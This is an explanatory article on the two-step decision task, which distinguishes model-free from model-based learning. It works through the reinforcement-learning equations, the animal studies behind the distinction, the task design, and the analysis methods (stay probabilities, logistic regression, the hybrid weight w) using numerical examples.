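# The two-step task: testing for model-based and model-free choice in people and artificial agents

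## Two ways of learning from reward

The two-step task is a short decision experiment used to study how a learner's past rewards affect its choices. In each trial, the learner makes two choices in a row, and the second may earn a small payment. The experimenter looks at how the result of one trial changes the first choice of the next. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), with 17 volunteers in a brain scanner. Other groups have since adapted it for children and rodents, and later for artificial neural networks and language models.

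The task separates two kinds of learning. A model-free learner comes to favour actions that have led to reward, without representing where those actions lead. A model-based learner uses what it knows about where actions lead to work out which action is best now. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards to choose well. The distinction is older, and psychologists first argued about it in connection with experiments on cats in boxes and rats in mazes.

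### The basic terms, on a drive home

A commuter driving home from the office can turn left for a bridge or right for a tunnel. A *state* is a situation she can be in, such as being at the office exit, approaching the bridge or approaching the tunnel. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a result is, here 1 for getting home on time and 0 for getting home late. The *value* of an action is the total reward she can expect to follow from it, including reward that arrives several steps later. Turning left brings no immediate reward, but it has value because it may lead to an easy crossing that gets her home on time. A *transition model* lists the probability of each next state for every state and action. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

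Suppose the bridge gets her home on time on 80% of evenings and the tunnel on 70%. After enough evenings, either kind of learner will value the left turn at about 0.8 and the right turn at about 0.7, and will turn left. An observer could not tell which kind of learner she is. Then one afternoon, before she sets off, she hears on the radio that the bridge has closed.

If the commuter is model-based, she changes one entry in her table (the bridge no longer leads home on time) and uses the table to recalculate the value of each turn. The left turn is now worth 0 and the right turn is still worth 0.7, so she takes the tunnel that same evening. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that this is efficient, because correcting one part of the model updates every value that depends on that part.

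If she is model-free, she has no table to correct. She has a stored number for each action, and that number moves only when she takes the action and meets a *prediction error*, the difference between the value she received or newly estimated and the value she expected. Suppose that in state s she takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The standard update is then:

δ = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

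new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · δ

Here δ is the prediction error, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action, V(s′) is the stored value of the state she has just reached, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. V(s′) estimates the reward still to come, so she can learn from a step that earned nothing.

That stand-in also makes her slow to respond to the closure, even though she heard about it on the radio. With a learning rate of 0.5, she turns left on the first evening and reaches the approach, where the stored value is still 0.8. The prediction error is zero, so the value of the left turn doesn't change. At the barrier the error is −0.8, and the value of the approach falls to 0.4. On the second evening she turns left again and reaches the approach, now worth 0.4. The error of −0.4 lowers the value of the left turn to 0.6. On the third evening she takes the tunnel, because its value of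 0.7 is now higher.

Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, also use the example of a blocked route home to explain why a model-free learner cannot simply adjust its values when told of the blockage. Each stored value is a single sum over everything that used to follow the action. It does not record how much of the total depended on the bridge, so the learner cannot subtract that part.

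Model-based choice is more flexible, but it takes more computation. Looking up a stored value takes almost no effort, while planning ahead takes time and memory, and the amount of computation grows with every branch considered. When a task has enough steps, a full search is impractical. Model-free learning needs a lot of experience before its stored values are accurate, but in a stable environment they do become accurate, and its choices are then as good as a planner's. The two methods can also be combined. Drummond and Niv give the example of a chess player who searches a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by a stored sense of what such positions are worth. "Model-free" and "model-based" are therefore better understood as kinds of computation than as kinds of people.

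### What cats and rats do

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike was the first to study the model-free idea experimentally. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) describes how he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. A cat could get out by a simple act, such as clawing a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Thorndike timed each escape, put the cat back and repeated the trial until the time was short and practically constant.

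Thorndike drew the law of effect from such records. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, and those followed by discomfort become less so. In this account, the food strengthens the link between box and movement, but what the cat learns does not include the food. Thorndike explicitly rejected the view that the idea of an act's result can by itself bring about the act. He held that the law of effect and a law of exercise (repetition also strengthens a connection) together account "for all learning".

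Edward Tolman disagreed. He proposed that animals learn what leads to what and carry a "cognitive map" that they can consult when they have a reason to. His best-known evidence is a 1930 experiment with Charles Honzik, in which rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, while another found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the experiment, the second group was doing as well as the first by day 12. One meal could hardly have stamped in every correct turn overnight. The law of exercise doesn't explain the result well either, since a rat that wanders a maze without reward practises the wrong turns along with the right ones. The simplest explanation is that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no use for it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

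Latent learning shows that animals can pick up the structure of a place without reward. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others asked a narrower question: when an animal performs an act that it learned for a reward, does it act because it expects that reward? Their method, reward devaluation, has three phases:

- **Training.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
- **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting lithium chloride after it has eaten, which makes it feel ill.
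- **Test.** The lever returns, but pressing it now delivers nothing. Without food there is no fresh experience of the pellets at the lever, so the test reflects only what the rat already knew.

A rat that presses because it expects those pellets should now press less, while one that relies on a stored value for pressing should keep pressing, because nothing has yet happened at the lever to change that value. Researchers call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual.

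Rats show both patterns, depending largely on how much training they have had. In the studies that Drummond and Niv review, rats with moderate training (four daily sessions, for example) pressed much less after devaluation, while rats with extensive training (15 sessions) kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Brain lesions can reverse either result. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, makes heavily trained rats respond to devaluation again, and damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes moderately trained rats stop responding to it. Together, these two findings are hard to explain with a single mechanism that only gets stronger or weaker.

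When rats learn two actions for two different foods, however, their choices stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then reduced their hunger before the test. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. So a rat that keeps pressing is not necessarily acting from habit. On one interpretation, it may still be pursuing the food but not have learned that the food is worth less when it isn't hungry.

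A more basic weakness of devaluation is that it is poorly suited to tracking a strategy over time. Drummond and Niv note that the animal experiments rely on a single change in the environment followed by a test. The test cannot run for long or start afresh the next day, because each press without food teaches the animal that pressing no longer works. If the experimenter delivers the food instead, the animal learns the food's new value directly, so even a model-free learner adjusts. To see how control shifts with practice, a researcher needs separate groups of animals, each stopped at a different point in training. This method compares press rates at the end of training but does not show what each animal was doing along the way.

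### Two systems and one decision

If a brain can evaluate actions in both ways, it needs a way to choose between the evaluations when they differ. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a theory of this choice that connects the animal results to reinforcement learning. In their theory, the brain runs a model-based and a model-free controller in parallel and, for each action, uses whichever controller's value estimate is less uncertain.

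Both controllers estimate the same quantity. For an action that leads on to further choices, the definition is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in s′. In a final state, the value is the probability of reward. The model-based controller learns T and the rewards, then uses this formula to compute Q when it makes a choice, which Daw, Niv and Dayan call tree search. The model-free controller stores Q directly, which they call caching. Each controller keeps a best guess for Q and a spread of plausible values, and the controller with the smaller variance supplies the value for the decision.

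Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds. Tossing a coin known to be fair involves risk, because the outcome is random, but no uncertainty.

The caching and tree-search controllers are uncertain for different reasons. Caching uses experience inefficiently, because information about the end of a sequence reaches earlier steps only one step at a time. Tree search applies each new observation to all its value estimates at once, but Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that every step of search adds some computational noise. They also assume that the world may change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance and neither controller ever becomes fully certain.

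A simulated rat pressed a lever and then entered the food tray. Early in training, tree search gave more certain value estimates for both actions than caching did, so devaluing the food reduced both. With long training, caching took control of the lever press, because evaluating the press takes one more step of search than evaluating tray entry. Tree search kept control of tray entry, the action closest to the food. When the simulated rat had two actions and two foods, it had less experience with each, and the estimates from tree search remained more certain throughout. These results match the behaviour of real rats in all these conditions.

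That match deserves some caution, because the animal findings prompted the theory in the first place, and the model was meant to reproduce their direction rather than their size. One of the findings was also shaky. In the experiment cited for the greater sensitivity of the action nearest the food, the effect reached significance only after the control rats were pooled with two groups of lesioned rats. Other rules for sharing control are also possible. For example, Kool and colleagues propose that people plan only when the extra reward is worth the mental effort. To decide between such proposals, researchers need to watch control move from one system to the other, which a single test at the end of training does not allow.

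In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) adapted latent learning for people. Eighteen volunteers followed instructions through 80 unpaid trials of a small decision tree, then learned what each endpoint paid, and then chose freely. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 took the better option. A purely model-free learner could have done so only by luck, because it had received no rewards in the tree to learn from. Over the whole free session, a mixture of the model-based and model-free learners fitted the choices better than either alone, and the weight shifted from model-based to model-free as the trials went on.

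Even so, the most direct evidence was one choice per person. Because the payoffs stayed fixed, a model-free learner would in time arrive at the same preferences as a planner, and from then on it would be hard to tell from the choices which method had produced them. The commuter example has the same problem, because she turns left on an ordinary evening whichever method she uses, and the methods lead to different choices only when the road is closed. An experimenter could close a road every day, but each announcement might itself prompt people to plan. Researchers still needed a task in which the two kinds of learner would keep choosing differently without such announcements, so that they could estimate from choices alone how much each method contributed from one trial to the next.

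## The design of the task and what each learner does in it

Daw and colleagues' two-step task uses chance to distinguish model-free from model-based learners. A first choice usually leads to one situation but sometimes to another, and the chances of reward in each situation change slowly throughout the session. When a reward follows an unusual transition, the two kinds of learner draw opposite conclusions about what to choose next. This happens many times in a session, and the experimenter never has to announce a change.

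### One trial

The participant lies in the scanner with a button box. She sees two coloured boxes, each showing a Tibetan character, and has two seconds to pick one. The box she picks moves to the top of the screen and the other fades away. One of two second-stage states then appears, each with its own colour and pair of characters. She picks again, and the screen shows either a pound coin or a zero. Each coin earns her 20% of its face value. After a pause of about three seconds, the next trial begins with the original pair of boxes.

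Some labels make the structure easier to follow. Call the first-stage options A and B, and the second-stage states pink and blue. Pink offers options C and D, and blue offers E and F. The first choice sets the odds of reaching each state:

| First choice | Pink (options C and D) | Blue (options E and F) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, common | 30%, rare |
| B | 30%, rare | 70%, common |

The transition to blue is therefore rare after A and common after B. The first choice never produces a reward directly. Options C, D, E and F each have their own probability of reward, and these four probabilities change independently. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe this as the version most human studies had used.

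### The reasons for the design

If A always led to pink and B always led to blue, a reward in pink would make both learners favour A. Rare transitions can make them disagree. Suppose the participant picks A, lands in blue and wins. A model-free learner credits A, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue and so favours B, which usually leads there. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also identify the rare transitions as the feature that lets an experimenter tell the learners apart.

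Daw and colleagues give no reason for choosing exactly 70%, but the probability of a common transition can't be too close to 50% or 100%. Near 50%, A and B would lead to almost the same mixture of states, so a planner would have little reason to prefer either. Near 100%, there would be almost no rare transitions, and those are the informative trials. A session of 201 trials contains about 60 rare transitions at 70%, but would contain about 20 at 90%.

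The transition probabilities stay fixed because the researchers wanted to study how people track rewards. Gläscher and colleagues had instead kept the payoffs stable to study how people learn transitions. Fixed probabilities also make choices after rare transitions easier to interpret. If A could start leading mostly to blue, a participant who chose A and landed in blue might reasonably suspect that this had happened. If she then won, she might repeat A because of her model of the task, and her choice would look the same as a model-free one.

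The four reward probabilities, by contrast, change after every trial. The computer adds to each a small random number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so about two-thirds of the steps are smaller than 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Because the steps accumulate, a probability without limits would typically end up about 0.25 away from its starting point after 100 trials. The task sets limits at 0.25 and 0.75, and a probability that would cross one of them bounces back into the range.

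This drift is mainly meant to keep participants learning, since with fixed payoffs they could settle on one option and repeat it. Daw and colleagues' 2005 theory also held that constant change should favour planning, because it does more harm to stored action values than to planning. The drift should also keep the balance between the two methods roughly steady, so that a single number can describe each person's mixture for the whole session. Consistent with this, Daw and colleagues found no significant trend towards habit as the session went on.

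Each small change in a reward probability also works like a mild devaluation or revaluation, repeated throughout the session. But the learners differ even without these changes. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports that simulated learners still showed their usual difference when every option had a fixed 0.5 probability of reward.

Keeping each reward probability between 0.25 and 0.75 makes every option's outcome uncertain and makes wins and losses about equally common. However, the options are often similar. Kool and colleagues put the average difference between two reward probabilities at about one-sixth, so picking the better option earns only a little more. In their simulations of the original task, agents that relied more on planning did not earn more money. Later versions of the task try to correct this weakness.

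Several smaller design choices prevented irrelevant preferences from affecting the results. The Tibetan characters had no relevant meaning, so participants had no obvious reason to prefer one at the start. The computer shuffled the left and right positions of the options from trial to trial, so a preference for one button would not look like a preference for one option. The researchers also varied the colour of each state between participants.

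Participants completed 201 trials in three blocks of 67, with breaks between blocks. Daw and colleagues do not explain why they chose this total. Each person saw about 60 rare transitions, about 30 of which ended in a reward, a modest number for judging one individual. Participants missed the two-second deadline on about two trials each, and the researchers excluded those trials.

Before the scan, participants played 50 practice trials with a different set of symbols. This let them get used to the two stages and the changing rewards without forming any preference among the symbols they would see later. They were told that the reward probabilities would change but the transition probabilities would not. They were also told that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the second-stage states, but not which option led to which.

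These instructions gave participants nearly the whole transition model and left one fact for them to learn. A person who understood the instructions could plan from early in the session, so the task is more a test of whether people use a model than of whether they can learn one. This assumes that the instructions are clear. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that more detailed instructions led people to make mainly model-based choices.

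### The model-free learner

For the model-free learner, Daw and colleagues used an algorithm called SARSA(λ). SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the items that go into each update. The learner stores six values, one for each option from A to F. Each option appears in only one state, so Q(A) can stand for the value of choosing A in the first-stage state, Q(E) for the value of choosing E in blue, and so on.

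Let a₁ be the option that the learner picks at the first stage, a₂ the option that it picks at the second stage, and r the reward, which is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing. Each trial produces two prediction errors:

δ₁ = Q(a₂) − Q(a₁)

δ₂ = r − Q(a₂)

The first error, δ₁, arises at the second stage and measures how much better or worse the learner's position is than the learner expected when it made its first choice. For this comparison, the general rule in the previous section used the stored value of the new state, while SARSA uses the stored value of the option the learner picks there. δ₁ includes no reward because the first stage gives none. The second error, δ₂, arises when the coin or the zero appears.

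At the end of the trial, the learner has made these changes:

new Q(a₂) = old Q(a₂) + α₂ · δ₂

new Q(a₁) = old Q(a₁) + α₁ · δ₁ + α₁ · λ · δ₂

The learning rates for the two stages, α₁ and α₂, each lie between 0 and 1. Daw and colleagues let them differ because people may learn differently from reaching a state than from receiving money, and because people try each second-stage option less often than each first-stage option.

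The remaining symbol, λ (lambda), also runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the final surprise directly changes the value of the first choice. It is called the eligibility parameter because it determines how far an earlier choice is still eligible for credit when the reward arrives. Daw and colleagues cleared this eligibility at the end of every trial because the instructions presented each trial as a separate episode.

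Feher da Silva and Hare combine the first-stage changes into one equation, which makes the role of λ easier to see:

new Q(a₁) = (1 − α₁) · old Q(a₁) + α₁ · [(1 − λ) · old Q(a₂) + λ · r]

The value of the first choice moves towards the target in square brackets. When λ is 1, the target is the reward. When λ is 0, the target is the value the second-stage option already had, and the current trial's reward has no immediate effect on the first choice. When λ is between 0 and 1, the target is a mix of the two.

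The commuter in the previous section learned with λ equal to 0. If λ had been 1, the left turn would have lost value on the first evening, and she would have tried the tunnel a day earlier.

None of these equations contains the probability of a transition. A model-free learner can tell the pink state from the blue one and stores separate values for the options in each, but it has no record of how A and B are connected to the two states. It therefore makes the same kind of update after a rare transition as after a common one.

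### The model-based learner

A model-based learner needs to know where each first-stage option leads and how good the second-stage options are. The instructions allow only two maps of the transitions. In the first, A leads mainly to pink and B to blue, and in the second, the reverse. Daw and colleagues assumed that people count the moves that support each map. Moves from A to pink or from B to blue support the first, and all other moves support the second. The learner adopts the map with more support and assumes that each first-stage option leads to its usual color with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3.

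This count quickly becomes reliable. If the true probability is 70%, it indicates the correct map about 84% of the time after five trials and about 95% after 15. Daw and colleagues report that this scheme fitted people's choices better than the usual method of gradually estimating each transition probability.

The learner's estimates of the second-stage options come from the same update as before, with the prediction error δ₂. No further state follows the second choice, so there is nothing to plan, and the value of an option is just its estimated chance of paying. The two learners are therefore identical at the second stage. The "model-based" learner in this task still learns about rewards by trial and error, and it differs from the model-free learner only in how it values A and B:

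Q_MB(A) = P(pink | A) · max[Q(C), Q(D)] + P(blue | A) · max[Q(E), Q(F)]

Q_MB(B) = P(pink | B) · max[Q(C), Q(D)] + P(blue | B) · max[Q(E), Q(F)]

The subscript MB stands for model-based. P(pink | A) is the probability of reaching pink after choosing A, and max[Q(C), Q(D)] is the larger of the two values in pink. The learner uses the larger value because it expects to pick the better option when it gets there. The formula is the tree-search formula from the previous section applied to a tree with two branches. The learner recalculates both values on every trial from its latest estimates.

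With transitions of 0.7 and 0.3, subtracting the second equation from the first gives a simpler rule:

Q_MB(A) − Q_MB(B) = 0.4 · (best value in pink − best value in blue)

The planner prefers A whenever the best option in pink has a higher estimated value than the best option in blue. The worse option in each state doesn't affect the first choice. If the planner picks A, lands in blue, tries the worse option there and wins nothing, its estimate of that option falls, but its preference between A and B stays the same. A model-free learner with λ equal to 1 would lower its estimate of A after the same trial.

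This is a narrow kind of planning, because it involves thinking only one step ahead in a very small tree. Daw and colleagues regard reasoning through a sequence of states as the defining feature of model-based learning, but they acknowledge that other researchers also use the term for learning about the structure of a task that has no sequence.

### From values to choices

Neither set of equations yet produces a choice. A learner could always pick the option with the higher value, but people don't behave so consistently. A learner that did so would also be slow to notice when an option it had stopped trying became better. Daw and colleagues therefore used the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

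P(A) = exp(β · Q(A)) / [exp(β · Q(A)) + exp(β · Q(B))]

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The values can come from either learner. With only two options, the rule depends solely on the difference between them:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

The parameter β, also called the inverse temperature, is the learner's sensitivity to that difference. When β is 0, the learner ignores the values and chooses at random. As β grows, the learner becomes more likely to pick the option with the higher value. With β at 5, an advantage of 0.1 for A gives a 62% chance of choosing A, and an advantage of 0.25 gives a 78% chance. The learner uses the same rule for second-stage choices, with a separate β for each stage in the 2011 analysis.

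Softmax also explains why it matters little that participants never heard the figure of 70%. A planner who believes the transitions are 70/30 multiplies the difference between pink and blue by 0.4, and a β of 5 brings the total multiplier to 2. A planner who believes they are 80/20 multiplies the difference by 0.6, and a β of about 3.3 gives the same total. Both would make each first-stage choice with the same probability, so a researcher cannot tell from those choices whether a person has a weak belief about the transitions or is just choosing more randomly.

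People also tend to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome. Daw and colleagues allowed for this by adding a constant, p, to the value of the first-stage option chosen on the previous trial. A positive p makes repeating that choice more likely, and a negative p makes it less likely. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) added a second constant for pressing the same key again. The options in their task changed position, so a person might stick with a key instead of an option.

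### A rewarded rare transition, worked through

Suppose all six options start with a value of 0.5, the average chance of reward in the task. Both learning rates are 0.5, λ is 1, β is 5, and there is no built-in tendency to repeat choices. The learning rate and β are close to the median first-stage values Daw and colleagues estimated for their participants, 0.54 and 5.19. The model-based learner already knows that A leads mainly to pink.

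On this trial the learner picks A, makes a rare transition to blue, picks E and wins a coin.

The model-free learner first compares E with A. Both have a value of 0.5, so the first prediction error is zero. The coin then produces the second:

δ₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

This raises the value of E:

new Q(E) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75

Because λ is 1, the same error raises the value of A by the full amount:

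new Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 · 0.5 = 0.75

B stays at 0.5, since the learner didn't choose it. The softmax rule gives the chance that the learner will pick A again on the next trial:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · 0.25)) ≈ 0.78

The model-based learner makes the same change at the second stage, so E rises to 0.75. The best value in blue is now 0.75 and the best value in pink is still 0.5. It then recalculates both first-stage values:

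Q_MB(A) = 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.75 = 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.75 = 0.15 + 0.525 = 0.675

Both options have gained value, because both can lead to blue. B has gained more, because it leads there more often, even though the learner did not choose it on this trial. The chance of repeating A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · (0.575 − 0.675))) ≈ 0.38

After the same win, the model-free learner will probably repeat A and the model-based learner will probably switch. If the learner had instead made a common transition to pink and won with C, the model-free learner would still value A at 0.75 and have a 0.78 chance of repeating it. The model-based values would swap, to 0.675 for A and 0.575 for B, and the chance of repeating A would be 0.62.

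The model-based learner's preference is weaker in both cases. Its two values differ by only 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the model-free learner, because the model-based calculation includes the chance that either option leads to either state. With the same β, the model-based learner's first choices look more random, although it uses more information.

Setting λ to 0 changes the model-free result. The coin still raises E to 0.75, but it no longer affects A directly. A could change only through the first prediction error, which was zero. A and B therefore both stay at 0.5, and the learner is equally likely to pick either on the next trial:

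| After a rewarded rare transition | Model-free, λ = 1 | Model-free, λ = 0 | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Chance of repeating A | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With λ at 0.57, the median that Daw and colleagues estimated, A's value would rise to about 0.64 and the chance of repeating A would be about 0.67. The model-based column would not change, because its calculation does not use λ.

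When λ is 0, the coin affects the first-stage values only on later trials. Suppose that the learner picks B next, makes a common transition to blue and picks E again. E is now worth 0.75 and B is worth 0.5, so the first prediction error is 0.25 and B rises to 0.625, whether or not E pays on this second visit. A reward that the learner won after choosing A has raised the value of B, as it would for a planner. Yet this learner has no transition model, and B's value rose only because the learner went from B to an option that had become more valuable. A low λ can therefore make a model-free learner resemble a model-based one over several trials, though not on the next choice in this example.

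The tendency to repeat choices affects how often the model-based learner stays with A too. Daw and colleagues estimated a median of 0.11 for p, which measures this tendency. Adding 0.11 to the value of A in the worked trial gives 0.685, just above B's 0.675, and raises the learner's chance of repeating A from 0.38 to 0.51. After a rewarded common transition, the same addition raises that chance from 0.62 to 0.74. A model-based learner with an ordinary tendency to repeat may therefore stay with A about half the time after a rewarded rare transition, so the experimenter cannot identify the learner from the rate of staying after one kind of trial and has to compare it with the rate after other kinds.

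## Reading a strategy from the choices

Researchers use two standard methods to estimate how much a participant's choices depended on planning. One compares how often she repeated her first-stage choice after different kinds of trial. The other fits a simulated learner, part model-free and part model-based, to her whole sequence of choices.

### Stay probabilities

To compare trials, the researcher first sorts them by whether the participant won and whether the transition was common or rare. For each of the four combinations, the researcher then calculates the stay probability, which is the fraction of trials where the participant made the same first-stage choice on the next trial. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes this as the most widely used way to analyse behaviour on the two-step task.

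The worked example in the previous section gave stay probabilities after a win. The same starting values (0.5 for every option, a learning rate of 0.5, λ of 1 and β of 5) also give the probabilities after a loss. If the model-free learner picks A and wins nothing, the value of A falls:

new Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (0 − 0.5) = 0.25

B is still worth 0.5, so the chance of repeating A is 1 / (1 + exp(5 · 0.25)), or about 0.22. This calculation does not use the transition.

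The model-based learner responds differently to the loss. Suppose it picked A, made a common transition to pink and won nothing with option C. Its estimate of C falls to 0.25, but D, the other option in pink, is still worth 0.5. The learner could pick D on its next visit to pink, so the best value there is still 0.5, the same as in blue. It therefore has no reason to prefer A or B. A loss in blue would also leave it with no preference, because one option there would still be worth 0.5.

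| Previous trial | Model-free learner stays | Model-based learner stays |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Reward after a rare transition | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| No reward after a common transition | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| No reward after a rare transition | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The effect of reward depends on the transition only in the model-based column. This reward-by-transition interaction is the usual sign of model-based choice.

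The four stay probabilities can be combined into two scores. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* defines a model-free index as the sum of the two stay probabilities after a reward minus the sum of the two after no reward. Its model-based index adds the probabilities for rewarded common and unrewarded rare trials, then subtracts the other two. In the table, the model-free learner scores about 1.11 on the model-free index and 0 on the model-based index, while the model-based learner scores 0 and about 0.24.

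The two values of 0.50 result from the equal starting values. If D and F had been worth only 0.25, the learner would have had no good alternative after losing with C or E, so a loss in pink would have lowered the best value there to 0.25 and made B more attractive. The chance of repeating A would have been 0.38 after an unrewarded common transition and 0.62 after an unrewarded rare one, the reverse of the probabilities after a win. After many trials, a learner usually has a favourite in each state, so a full session tends to show this crossover. Daw and colleagues found it when they simulated a model-based learner with parameters fitted to their participants' data.

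The equal starting values also make the model-based learner in the table stay more often after common transitions (0.56 on average) than after rare ones (0.44). That difference disappears in the version with the weaker second options.

### The logistic regression

The four averages alone do not show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. To test this, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a two-way result, here staying or switching, from several factors at once. In the form that Feher da Silva and Hare write out, with b for the coefficients to keep them separate from the softmax β, it is:

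P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b₀ + b₁ · R + b₂ · T + b₃ · R · T]))

R is +1 if the previous trial brought a reward and −1 if it did not. T is +1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. Their product, R · T, is therefore +1 after a rewarded common or an unrewarded rare transition, and −1 after the other two kinds of trial. Each coefficient measures one influence on staying:

- b₀ is the general tendency to repeat a choice, whatever happened.
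- b₁ is the effect of reward, the sign of model-free learning.
- b₂ is the effect of the transition by itself.
- b₃ is the reward-by-transition interaction.

The function has the same form as the two-option softmax rule, so the sum in square brackets corresponds to β times the difference in value. For the model-free learner in the table, b₁ is 1.25 and the other coefficients are 0. For the model-based learner with a clear favourite in each state, b₃ is 0.5 and the others are 0.

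People's coefficients are less tidy. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* includes an experiment in which 100 people played the original version of the task with varying stakes. The estimates were 0.83 for the general tendency to stay, 0.22 for reward, 0.04 for the transition and 0.16 for the interaction. If the coding was +1 and −1 as above, and we ignore the very small effects of the stakes, these estimates give stay probabilities of about 78% after a rewarded common transition, 70% after a rewarded rare one, 62% after an unrewarded common one and 67% after an unrewarded rare one. The average participant stayed more often than not after every kind of trial. The evidence about strategy is in differences of a few percentage points around that high baseline, so the analysis needs many choices.

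Choices from the same person are not independent, and people differ. Daw and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical regression, which gives each person a separate set of coefficients and treats those sets as samples from a wider population. They then tested whether each coefficient's population average differed from zero. Without the hierarchical structure, a few people with strong habits could make an effect look general.

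### What the first 17 participants did

In the 2011 experiment, reward made people more likely to repeat their first-stage choice, which a purely model-based learner should not show. If reward had no average effect in the population, a result this strong would occur in fewer than one in 100 million experiments. The interaction between reward and transition was also significant, and a model-free learner that simply repeats rewarded choices should not show it. With no true interaction, a result this strong would occur in fewer than one in 20,000 experiments. The transition had no significant effect by itself, as Daw and colleagues expected for both kinds of learner. People also had a strong overall tendency to repeat their first-stage choice.

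A group average could show both effects because everyone mixes the two strategies, or because some people only plan and others only follow habit. The individual estimates suggest that some participants mixed the strategies and others used just one. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 participants, and the interaction was reliably positive in 10. Seven participants showed both effects, so another seven showed only the effect of reward and three showed only the interaction.

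These counts are rough. The hierarchical method adjusts each person's estimate using the group's results, which pulls unusual estimates towards the average. Each person also had only about 30 rewarded rare transitions, so a participant without a reliable interaction may have planned a little or not at all.

### The hybrid model

The regression gives separate evidence for each strategy, but it does not describe a learner that could have produced the choices. Daw and colleagues therefore fitted a hybrid model, similar to the mixture that Gläscher and colleagues had used a year earlier. The model runs the model-free and model-based calculations side by side on every trial and averages their values for each first-stage option:

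Q_net(A) = w · Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(A)

Q_MF(A) is the stored model-free value and Q_MB(A) is the value from planning. The weight w sets the share of planning, from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). The second stage needs no weight because both calculations give the same values there.

The softmax rule then turns the averaged values into a choice, with the tendency to repeat included:

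P(A) = exp(β · [Q_net(A) + p · rep(A)]) / {exp(β · [Q_net(A) + p · rep(A)]) + exp(β · [Q_net(B) + p · rep(B)])}

The term rep(A) is 1 if the learner chose A on the previous trial and 0 otherwise, and rep(B) works the same way for B. These terms capture a tendency to repeat the previous choice, which researchers call perseveration or stickiness. Without them, the fitting procedure would have to account for repeated choices through the learned values, which could distort the estimate of w.

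Take the worked trial again, in which the learner chose A, made a rare transition to blue and won. With w at 0.39, the median that Daw and colleagues estimated, and p set to 0 for simplicity, the averaged values are:

Q_net(A) = 0.39 · 0.575 + 0.61 · 0.75 ≈ 0.682

Q_net(B) = 0.39 · 0.675 + 0.61 · 0.5 ≈ 0.568

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · [0.682 − 0.568])) ≈ 0.64

After a rewarded rare transition, the hybrid learner's chance of staying lies between the model-free learner's 0.78 and the planner's 0.38. Its chance would be 0.72 after a rewarded common transition and 0.32 after an unrewarded transition of either kind. The hybrid learner therefore shows both an effect of reward and an interaction between reward and transition type, as the participants did. Adding the median p of 0.11, the tendency to repeat the previous first-stage choice, raises the chance of staying to 0.82 after a rewarded common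 transition, 0.75 after a rewarded rare one, and 0.45 after an unrewarded one of either kind.

The model blends the two values on every trial, so a w of 0.39 does not mean that she planned on 39% of trials. But the choices may not distinguish blending from planning on only some trials. A learner that planned on a random 39% of trials and used stored values on the rest would repeat A after the worked trial with a probability of 0.62, almost the same as the blended learner's 0.64.

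The weight w also does not measure planning's share of the influence on a choice, because that share depends on the size of the value differences too. In the worked trial, the model-free values of A and B differ by 0.25 and the model-based values by only 0.1, so the model-free values have more effect at equal weight. The learner would be more likely to switch than to stay only if w exceeded about 0.71.

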